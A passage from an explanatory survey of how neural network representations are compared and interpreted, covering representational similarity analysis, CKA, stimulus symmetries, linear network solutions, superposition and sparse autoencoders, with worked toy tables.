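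Later papers discuss the problem, but the correction is still one of several options. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists input similarity, features that occur together in the inputs, and the number of inputs as sources of error. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) used the corrected CKA in its analysis, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites the correction alongside others designed for particular measures.

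Untrained networks can also look good for reasons this correction was not designed to address. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) re-examines a comparison with brain scans in which an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. It traces that advantage to how the earlier analysis normalised the responses, which let the overall strength of the response to each image dominate the distances.

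### Symmetries in the stimuli

Cui and colleagues considered networks that look alike but do different things. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe layers that serve equally well for the same task but have different distances. Their simplest example is a layer of four units that respond to a direction, such as the direction of a compass needle. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

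The four preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, so changing φ rotates all the tuning curves together. For any φ from 0° up to 90°, four test stimuli produce these activations:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

Only unit 1 responds to both 0° and 90°, so the dot product of the activations for these neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ. Opposite stimuli have no active unit in common, and their dot product is always 0. Each row has a length of 1, because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. The dot product is therefore also the cosine similarity, and the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product:

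| φ | Similarity of neighbours | Squared distance, neighbours | Squared distance, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.43 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At φ = 45°, neighbours are closer together than opposites, and the squared distances correlate perfectly with a model matrix of angular differences. At φ = 0°, all four stimuli are equally far apart, so the correlation is undefined, and this matrix alone shows no sign that the stimuli form a ring.

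The layer nevertheless carries the direction equally well at every φ. If each unit is drawn as an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its activation, the arrows add up to one that points in the direction of the stimulus. For a stimulus at 0° and φ = 30°, unit 1 contributes an arrow of length 0.87 at 30°, and unit 4 one of length 0.5 at 300°. Their sum is an arrow of length 1 at 0°. The weights that read out the direction have to rotate with φ, but the answer stays the same.

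Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this for tasks that respect the symmetry. Turning the stimulus must either turn the correct answer by the same angle, as in reporting where the needle points, or leave the answer unchanged, as in recognising that the object is a needle. Stimuli must be equally common in all directions, and errors must count equally in all of them. Under these conditions, every readout at one φ has a counterpart at any other φ with exactly the same average error. The result also holds with noise, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the activations.

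The proof does not cover tasks that single out particular directions, such as sounding an alarm only when the needle points north. On such tasks, φ may affect how well a network performs, and a difference in the distances could reflect a real difference in what the layer is useful for.

The effect also shrinks quickly as units are added. If each unit still responds to half the circle, the range of the similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to 0.10 with eight and about 0.02 with sixteen. Layers with thousands of units can still have the problem, because narrower tuning increases the range again and training can reduce the number of units that effectively differ. In one simulation, 15 units came to share only four preferred directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of the 15.

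To test the effect on images, the researchers rotated a picture of one handwritten Japanese character to 180 different angles and trained a thousand small networks to compress and reconstruct the pictures. The hidden units became tuned to ranges of angles that roughly covered the circle, with a different φ in each network. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two pictures 25° apart depended strongly on φ (r = 0.76), while the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the difference in φ grew (correlation −0.91), so networks that reconstructed the pictures equally well could look quite different.

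In three standard image models, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, the distances between rotated pictures also depended on the starting angle. This is much weaker evidence that distances can mislead, because most objects have a usual way up, and so different rotations are probably not equivalent for the task of recognising objects in photographs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present the finding only as proof that such dependence can exist in these models. They do not claim that it is common or that it makes no difference to what the models can do.

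Correcting for input similarity does not remove the effect. In the four-unit example, stimuli 90° apart have an input similarity of cos 90° = 0, so subtracting any multiple of it leaves sin φ cos φ unchanged. More generally, the correction subtracts the same table for every φ, so the differences between the tables for different φ remain.

### What better stimuli and regression can repair

Stimulus design can separate properties that usually occur together, as in the images that combined every category with every type of shape. It can also correct for a known symmetry. Rotating all the tuning curves changes the distances in the same way as rotating all the stimuli in the opposite direction, so a researcher can test many starting angles and average over all pairs the same angle apart. In the four-unit layer, the average similarity of directions 90° apart is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every φ.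 But the researcher must know the symmetry in advance, which is much harder for a collection of photographs than for the directions of a compass needle.

Regression on rival properties can reveal a property hidden by a stronger one. In the idealised calculation for the easy and hard properties, regression would give both a positive weight, in the ratio of ten to one. But the researcher must first think of the hard property. There are 35,960 ways to choose four entries from a list of 32, and someone who did not know the task would have little reason to test whether one particular set has an odd sum.

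The weights also don't show how much the network relies on each property. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that RSA and CKA are sensitive to duplicated units. If the made-up layer contained ten copies of unit A instead of one, the weight for shape would rise from 1 to 10 and overtake the weight for colour, although the layer would carry no new information and the output could stay the same.

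One might instead adjust the measure so that every direction in activation space counts equally, whatever its variance. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this would replace one bias with another. In their small network, only two dimensions of the last layer affect the two outputs, and an adjusted measure would give the other dimensions the same weight as those two. They recommend describing a network's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the activity responsible for each part of it. In their example, this would soon show that the strongest pattern in the layer explains only one of the two outputs. For a system that performs many tasks, describing the behaviour is already difficult.

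Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for doing arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The encryption is designed to hide the structure that an analysis of distances would look for, even though every step of the computation depends on the hidden numbers. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits of this kind may lead brains and artificial networks to use simpler representations.

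## Do two systems with the same pattern of distances compute the same thing?

Researchers use RSA more often to compare networks with brains or with one another than to compare a layer with a property such as shape. In those comparisons, both matrices come from systems whose workings are partly unknown. When the distances agree, many researchers infer that the systems also process images in similar ways, since it seems unlikely that unrelated processes would produce the same distances.

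For example, in 2016 Cichy and co-authors found that the distances in a network trained to categorise objects corresponded to those in recordings of human brains. They concluded that hierarchies in the human visual system arise from the demands of categorising objects in everyday life. This claim about how the brain came to work as it does goes well beyond the agreement between two matrices.

### Nine networks and one brain region

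In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) examined how much such a match depends on the network. They used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and scenes, which gave 1,891 pairwise distances per person in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They compared these distances with those in nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers. They also made an untrained version of each network with random weights.

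At first, no layer of any network reached the noise ceiling, and only five of the nine networks had any layers that matched IT significantly better after training than before. Storrs and colleagues then fitted the networks to the brain data. For each layer, they found the 100 directions in activation space along which a separate set of 3,020 photographs varied most, and computed a dissimilarity matrix for each direction. They chose non-negative weights so that the weighted sum of these matrices best matched the matrix for IT, and then combined the layers in the same way. To guard against overfitting, they tested the result only on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

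Fitting can correct a layer that has the right features in the wrong proportions. In the made-up layer, colour adds 9 to the squared distances and shape adds 1. Suppose a brain region separates the same four inputs by 1 for colour and 9 for shape. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is then 0.5. If we divide colour's contribution to the layer's distances by 9 and multiply shape's by 9, the correlation becomes 1.

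Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124 per cent. All nine networks then predicted IT about equally well. Deeper networks did not predict it detectably better (r = 0.20), but nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

If nine quite different networks do equally well, we can't use their scores to choose one as an account of how the brain recognises objects. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks' shared design matters more than their differences. All nine pass information in one direction through many layers of filters, each covering a small part of the image. But the networks also learned the same task from nearly the same photographs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shared design from that of the shared training.

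The fitting also makes the match harder to interpret. With different weights, the same networks could also predict V1's distances, which are very different from those in IT. A good fit therefore shows that a weighted combination of the network's features can reproduce a region's distances, but not that those features have the same importance in both. The noise ceiling was also low. Even an ideal model would have had a correlation of only about 0.4 with one person's distances, so the data were too noisy to test much of the finer detail.

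### Different properties, similar distances

A match can also come from the choice of pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that responds only to how objects reflect light and another that responds only to their shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems produce similar distances for these objects. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect.

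In their simplest simulation, Dujmović and colleagues use points on a plane as inputs. One system compares inputs by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the inputs cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 apart and lie in very different directions, so both systems separate the clusters and their matrices correlate strongly. When the inputs cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the system that uses angles no longer separates the clusters and the correlation is low. They call this change in correlation, which comes from changing only the inputs, a modulation effect.

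They then planted a similar coincidence in photographs from ten categories by adding a single pixel to each, at a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.9 with the distances between categories in a normally trained network. A second network trained on the marked photographs classified them perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel, so it evidently relied on the pixel. Although the normal network ignored the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks on marked photographs was about as high as between two normally trained ones. Pixel positions unrelated to the normal network's distances gave much lower scores.

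The method also worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a 5-by-5-pixel patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

The researchers had copied the target distances into the pixel positions, which is unlikely to happen by accident, so they ran another simulation based only on the hierarchy of categories. They placed the pixels for animate things close together and far from those for inanimate things, with faces closer to one another than to bodies. Networks trained on these images matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave significantly lower scores. Real properties could follow such a hierarchy too, since dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, colour and texture.

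The pixels are still artificial, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such a coincidence explains any published match. But their experiments show that two systems can get a high similarity score while relying on completely different properties. Testing on held-out pictures, as Storrs and colleagues did, does not solve the problem if the whole collection contains the same coincidence. A better test uses pictures for which the competing explanations predict different distances.

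On one philosophical view, known as holism, representing things consists in having internal states with a certain pattern of similarities. Two systems with matching distances would then have similar representations by definition. But this definition does not tell us whether the systems use shape or reflected light. The modulation effect is also awkward for holism, because the same two systems would represent things alike for one set of pictures and differently for another.

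### Choosing a distance, choosing a mechanism

Even with well-chosen pictures, the choice of distance measure can determine which network seems most like the brain. Suppose a brain region responds to inputs a, b and c with the activity patterns (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (3, 2, 1). The table compares this region with two invented networks, each with the same distances by both measures.

| Pair | Brain region, Euclidean | Brain region, correlation | Network P | Network Q |
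|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 17.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a and c | 2.8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b and c | 17.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With Euclidean distance, the region's correlation is about 1 with network P and −0.49 with network Q. With correlation distance, it is −0.5 with P and 1 with Q.

Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that this dependence undermines RSA as evidence about mechanisms. In a mechanistic explanation, the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism, and the dependencies between those parts must correspond to causal relations in the brain. Euclidean and correlation distance treat different aspects of the activity as the representation, so they pick out different types of mechanism. To choose between them, we would need to know which aspect matters for recognising objects, and RSA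 provides no way to find out. Grujičić concludes that RSA cannot establish that these networks explain how the brain actually recognises objects. The networks may not even show how it could, because researchers build them with too little theoretical guidance to narrow down the possible solutions.

The argument is weaker if independent evidence can favour one measure. *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022) mentions two studies suggesting that, for some stimuli, measures other than correlation distance better capture how the brain reads out its own activity. But one of the studies assumes that the brain passes on whatever a classifier can decode from its activity, an assumption Kieval considers problematic.

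Kieval is nevertheless more favourable to RSA. No two networks, biological or artificial, are the same unit for unit, so it is unreasonable to expect their parts to correspond one to one. They may still share a causal pattern that appears only in an idealised description, and RSA can link a network to the brain's mechanism indirectly, through that pattern. On this view, leaving out detail is a normal part of modelling, though it can bias the result. Kieval's example is an analysis of IT in which the division between faces and bodies faded as researchers included more voxels, and had almost disappeared at 10,000.

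The two positions are compatible if RSA identifies a candidate pattern and other evidence, such as interventions, shows that the pattern is causal. Grujičić's objection applies to anyone who treats the RSA score as enough both to identify the pattern and to show that it is causal.

### What a linear network leaves free

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, first published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out exactly how far function and distances can come apart in a very simple kind of network. It has two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them, so its output is

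ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units, and W₂ holds the weights from there to the output. The hidden activations are W₁x. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many different pairs of W₁ and W₂ have the same product.

For example, let s be 1 for squares and 0 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and 0 for blue. Three networks with two hidden units each could all output s:

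| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Squared distance, colour differs | Squared distance, shape differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0 | unit 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | s | 3c | unit 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3s | c | unit 1 ÷ 3 | 1 | 9 |

Network 2 has the same activations as the made-up layer. The Pearson correlation between its squared distances and those of network 3 is −0.32, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Function can also change while the distances stay fixed. If network 2's output were unit 2 divided by 3, the output would indicate colour instead of shape, but the hidden activations would be the same.

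Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution:

- A general linear solution is any pair of W₁ and W₂ that makes the error on the training data as small as possible. Suppose the input includes a third number, t, that was always 0 during training. A network that outputs s + 5t is then a general linear solution, because the 5 never had any effect.
- A least-squares solution also makes the entries of the product W₂W₁ as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. Its output ignores t. All three networks in the table are of this kind.
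- A minimum representation-norm solution minimises the sum of the squared hidden activations on the training data and the squared output weights. In this example, unit 1 would be about 0.84s, and the output would multiply it by 1.19.
- A minimum weight-norm solution minimises the sum of all squared weights. Network 1 is one, with a sum of 2, compared with 11 for network 2.

General and least-squares solutions barely constrain the hidden activations. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. With either minimum-norm solution, by contrast, one can only rotate or reflect the hidden activations, which doesn't change the similarities between them. The training data therefore determine a unique similarity matrix for each type of minimum-norm solution. The two matrices generally differ. In the hierarchy task,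 the minimum representation-norm matrix reflected the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm matrix also reflected similarities among the inputs.

The researchers then moved networks at random among solutions of the same kind and compared their similarity matrices along the way. Scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but were imperfect when one solution minimised weights and the other minimised representations. RSA therefore tracks function reliably only when both networks are under the same constraint and that constraint forces a unique similarity matrix.

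Robustness to noise in the weights could be a reason to expect networks that compute the same function to have the same distance matrix. In network 2, the weight from unit 2 to the output is 0. If noise changes it to 0.1, the output shifts by 0.3 for every red input. The same change has no effect in network 1, where unit 2 is always 0. Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest expected error under such noise. Robustness to input noise and low error on new data do not force a unique matrix.

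They could not classify every solution for non-linear networks, but found similar freedom there. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned each training image to the same class as before. This proves that such solutions exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Before the change, the network's similarity matrix reflected the task, which fits the view that training from small initial weights favours solutions with small norms.

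### Two meanings of "function"

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient, but not necessary, for functional similarity. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result because the two papers define their terms differently. The results seem to conflict because network 2 could report either shape or colour from the same hidden activations.

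Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activations of two layers, X the input and Y the correct answer for some task. Almudévar and Ortega call the layers functionally similar for that task if neither contains any information about Y that the other lacks:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. The layers are representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y. If the input determines the correct answer, two layers with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer, so representational similarity is sufficient.

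Networks 1 and 2 show why two systems don't need the same pattern of distances to compute the same thing. Both hidden layers reveal the shape, so they are functionally similar for that task, but only network 2 retains the colour. Braun and colleagues would agree that the networks share a function but have different representations.

The two papers appear to conflict because they compare networks in different ways. Braun and colleagues define a network's function as what it actually outputs, so network 2 has a different function when it reports colour. Almudévar and Ortega ask what the best possible readout could obtain from the hidden layer, which does not depend on the network's output. Their theorem therefore does not show that two networks with matching hidden layers behave alike.

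"Representation" can also mean either the information a layer contains or the distances between its activations. Networks 2 and 3 contain the same information about the input, so they are representationally similar by the definition above, although their distances disagree. Almudévar and Ortega connect information to distances by limiting how we may convert one layer's activations into another's. We can convert network 2's activations exactly into network 3's if we may stretch each axis separately, but not if we may only rotate the space and rescale it as a whole. RSA is close to this stricter standard. In fully connected networks, RSA scores agreed closely with how well rotation and overall scaling could convert one layer into another (R² = 0.91).

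They tested the theory on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. To measure functional similarity, they used a method called stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small trained map into the later part of another network. They then compared the accuracy with that of the second network on its own. Almost every pair with representational similarity near 1 kept more than 95 per cent of the accuracy, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. They compared networks only with others of the same general type, and none was a transformer.

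These findings are consistent with the experiments on marked photographs. While the pixel was present, a readout could obtain the category from either network. Without the pixel, a readout could no longer obtain it from the pixel-trained network, and the RSA score was low. The theorem also assumes exact similarity, so it guarantees nothing about how two systems with an imperfect score on a few dozen pictures will behave on others.

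### Comparing weights instead of responses

Comparing weights avoids having to choose inputs. But comparing the numbers directly fails, because networks with different weights can compute the same function, as the three linear networks do. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called tensor similarity that allows for this. It applies to networks built entirely from sums and products, whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs. For example, one network might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and another x₁² − x₂². Their weights differ, but multiplying out the first expression gives the second.

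Tensor similarity is a form of cosine similarity between the coefficients of two such polynomials. It is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Multiplying out a deep network would produce far too many coefficients to store, so the algorithm works through the network layer by layer.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a particular trigger activates. They took a network that reads house numbers and trained it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. It did so 96 per cent of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed at 81 per cent. They then measured how clearly each kind of similarity separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor. The separation was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary pictures, 0.15 for a direct comparison of weights and 0.24 for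 tensor similarity. It rose to 0.43 for the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". Outputs on pictures with the diamond gave 0.62, but only someone who already knew the trigger could have run that comparison.

The measure does not apply to most current networks, because their non-linear functions are not polynomials. It also weights inputs as if they were random noise, so two networks that give the same outputs for every photograph can still get a low score. A score of 1 for two whole networks shows that they compute the same function up to scale, but not that they go through the same intermediate steps. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through networks as a next step.

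## Are single units the right thing to describe?

Activation maximisation describes a layer one unit at a time, while RSA uses distances that depend on all the layer's units together. The units' tuning determines the representational geometry, because anyone who knows every unit's activation for every input can compute the whole dissimilarity matrix. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances, so the distances alone do not determine the tuning.

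### One geometry, many sets of units

Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate how tuning affects geometry with neurons that respond to the orientation of a line. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, two lines 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different neurons, which puts them as far apart in activation space as two lines at right angles. With broader tuning, lines 30 degrees apart activate many of the same neurons and are much closer together than lines at right angles.

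The made-up layer shows why we cannot go back from the distances to the tuning. Suppose we replace units A and B with

P = (A + B)/√2 and Q = (B − A)/√2,

which rotates the activation space by 45 degrees.

| Input | A | B | P | Q | (P − Q)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

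Like the earlier rotation, this one leaves the Euclidean distances, and so the RSA results, unchanged. For example, the red and blue squares now differ by 2.12 on each unit, so their squared distance is still 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. But activation maximisation gives different results, because P prefers the red square and Q the red circle. A researcher might call P a red-square detector and Q a red-circle detector, and would find no unit tuned to shape alone.

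Yet the layer has lost no information, since (P − Q)/√2 equals A. The network can give the same outputs as before if the connection from A is replaced by connections from P and Q with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. Setting P to zero would have a different effect from setting A to zero, but the distances do not show this.

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a neuron's tuning curve as the projection of all the points in activation space onto one axis. Many sets of axes are compatible with the same geometry of points, so the geometry doesn't determine whether a few selective neurons encode a distinction or many neurons share it. But it does determine how well an ideal decoder could make the distinction, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't depend on the stimulus.

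### Random directions

P and Q are examples of directions in the activation space of A and B. A direction gives each unit a weight, and an input's activation along it is the weighted sum of the units' activations. Researchers can therefore collect the images that most activate any direction, just as they do for a single unit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions. They first used a classifier of handwritten digits and images it had not been trained on. The images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a convolutional network, with photographs from ImageNet, and the images for a given unit or random direction again seemed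 to share a theme.

They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents, and that the information lies in the activation space as a whole. But they judged the images by eye, and when the top images for a direction are digits with a similar stroke, that doesn't show that the network uses the direction for anything. The result better supports a narrower conclusion, that a coherent set of top images doesn't prove a unit is special.

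### Why a network might still favour its units

Rotating a layer is harmless only if no later step acts on its units separately. Many networks apply a function to each unit separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This function would change Q's activation for the blue square from −0.71 to 0. The value of (P − Q)/√2 would then fall from 1 to 0.5, and because the network outputs "square" only above 0.5, it would classify the blue square as a circle. A lower threshold would correct the answer, but the distances would still have changed. The function leaves A and B unchanged because they are never negative.

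Training can also single out a network's units. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the change to each weight separately, so its updates depend on which axes the weights refer to. *Contravariance Theory* traces favoured axes to the constraints of the task, based on the idea that hard tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on them tend to reach similar ones.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that copies of a small convolutional network, trained from different random starting weights, had more similar tuning in their own units than along randomly rotated axes, and that the similarity fell gradually as the rotation increased. If units were arbitrary axes, rotation should not have reduced the similarity. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotated a layer at random and tested whether further training of the later layers could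 undo the rotation. It concludes that the choice of axes matters, but that no single set of axes is necessary to reach the same accuracy.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to 12 language models, networks that learn to predict text. For each unit of one model, they found the unit of another model that correlated with it best on one set of sentences, then measured that pair's correlation on other sentences. They averaged these correlations over units, then repeated the procedure after rotating the second model's activation space.

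In the made-up layer, A and B would perfectly match a second network's shape unit and colour unit. After the rotation, the best matches would have correlations of 0.32 for shape and 0.95 for colour, an average of 0.63, even though no distance had changed.

The real differences were much smaller. The average correlation between one reference model and the others was 0.27 for the actual units and 0.25 after a random rotation, but the actual units did better in all 12 comparisons. They were also slightly better at matching brain scans of people reading, with correlations of 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052 after rotation. The same pattern appeared for grammatical correctness and for ratings of words' meanings.

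De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best-matching rotation, which did far better than the actual units. A single rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each. They therefore call the units "partially canonical", meaning their axes are neither arbitrary nor the best available. According to earlier work they cite, the actual units in vision networks come much closer to the best rotation.

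These results concern the residual stream, a running total to which each block of a language model adds its output. No function acts on its units one by one, so the argument about negative totals does not explain the preference. Most of the preference developed during training. In pairs of models that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, the actual units' average advantage was 0.014 at the end of training, compared with 0.003 before it, which was too small to distinguish from zero. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimiser as a possible cause but did not test this.

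### More features than units

A rotation can turn P and Q back into A and B because the layer has as many units as properties. Elhage and colleagues developed the superposition hypothesis in 2022, which holds that networks often have more features than units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. If there are more features than units, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and each unit takes part in many features.

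In an invented example, a layer has two units and three features, for fur, wheels and writing, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The last three columns give the activation along each feature's direction.

| Present in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur | Wheels | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
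| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a picture has only one of these features, the next layer can tell which one by setting negative values to zero. If the picture has both fur and wheels, the layer can still detect both, though each appears at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out, and the layer cannot distinguish the picture from one that has none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

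Superposition would explain why many units respond to several unrelated things. But these mixed responses alone do not show that units are arbitrary. As de Varda and colleagues point out, such a unit can still carry more information about one of those things than a random direction would.

### Learning new candidate units

No rotation of the two-unit layer can give fur, wheels and writing an axis each. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can, because they replace a layer's units with a larger number of candidate features. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An SAE takes a layer's list of activations h, converts it into a longer list of feature activations z, and computes a reconstruction ĥ = b + Dz. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training makes

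‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|

as small as possible on average. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most feature activations at or near zero. A larger λ favours using fewer features at the cost of a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

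In the invented example, suppose an SAE has learned the three directions and allows only activations of zero or more. For fur and wheels, h is (0.5, 0.87), and feature activations of (1, 1, 0) reproduce it exactly. With all three features present, h is (0, 0), and the sparsest way to reproduce that is to set every activation to zero. The SAE would therefore detect none of the three features in the picture, because it cannot recover information that the layer has lost.

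Unlike a rotation, switching from units to SAE features can change an RSA result. The squared distance between the picture with only fur and the picture with only wheels is 3 when measured on the activations of the layer's two units, but 2 when measured on the feature activations. The squared distance between the picture with only fur and the picture with both is 1 either way.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested whether people find such features easier to interpret than the original units. Its authors trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. They mixed visualisations of features and units, 640 per layer, and, without knowing which were which, rated whether each was interpretable. Sixteen non-experts did the same. Both groups judged the features clearly more interpretable than the units in every layer.

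The visualisations shown to raters included the most activating patches as well as whole images, because whole images are often uninformative for features in early layers. For example, one feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners only when the corner fitted inside a single patch, not when it fell across several. A whole image containing dozens of corners would hardly have revealed this.

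The study also went beyond top examples by plotting the activation of each feature that seemed to detect curves against the angle of curves in synthetic images. Each feature responded to a particular range of angles, and together the features covered all angles. These tuning curves are stronger evidence than the ratings, because top images for random directions can also look coherent and the ratings compared features only with units.

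An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input well with few features, not to find the features that the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known true features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. With a real network, nobody knows the true features, or even whether there is a single correct set.

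The survey also describes "splitting", in which several features share one concept, and "absorption", in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for animals might stay at zero for dogs because a separate dog feature covers them. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't represent dogs as animals.

### Preferred text

Most research on SAE features now concerns language models, where activation maximisation has to be adapted. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed slightly, because there is no token a small step from "cat" towards "dog". Gradient ascent can adjust the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any actual text.

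One alternative is to search over tokens directly, replacing one at a time and keeping the changes that raise the activation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, but only about 500,000 ways to change one token in any one of them. Like gradient ascent, this search can stop at a peak that is not the highest. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions a 2018 study that synthesised inputs for units in a small model of vision and language. Other researchers fed models short artificial sequences of words and looked for a theme among the most activating ones.

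More often, researchers run a large collection of real text through the model and read the passages that activate a unit most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong. They studied the 768 units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels included characters taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set alone suggested a clear interpretation of the unit, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

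To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for units, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of sentences drawn at random. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This repeats Szegedy and colleagues' finding in a language model, with blind annotators and a baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require a direction to represent anything. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, so the furthest sentences come from a different cluster in each.

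Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined pairs of a unit and a word. In the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose for 27 per cent of the pairs. Only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, so they recommend testing an interpretation on several collections of text.

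### Distances between sentences

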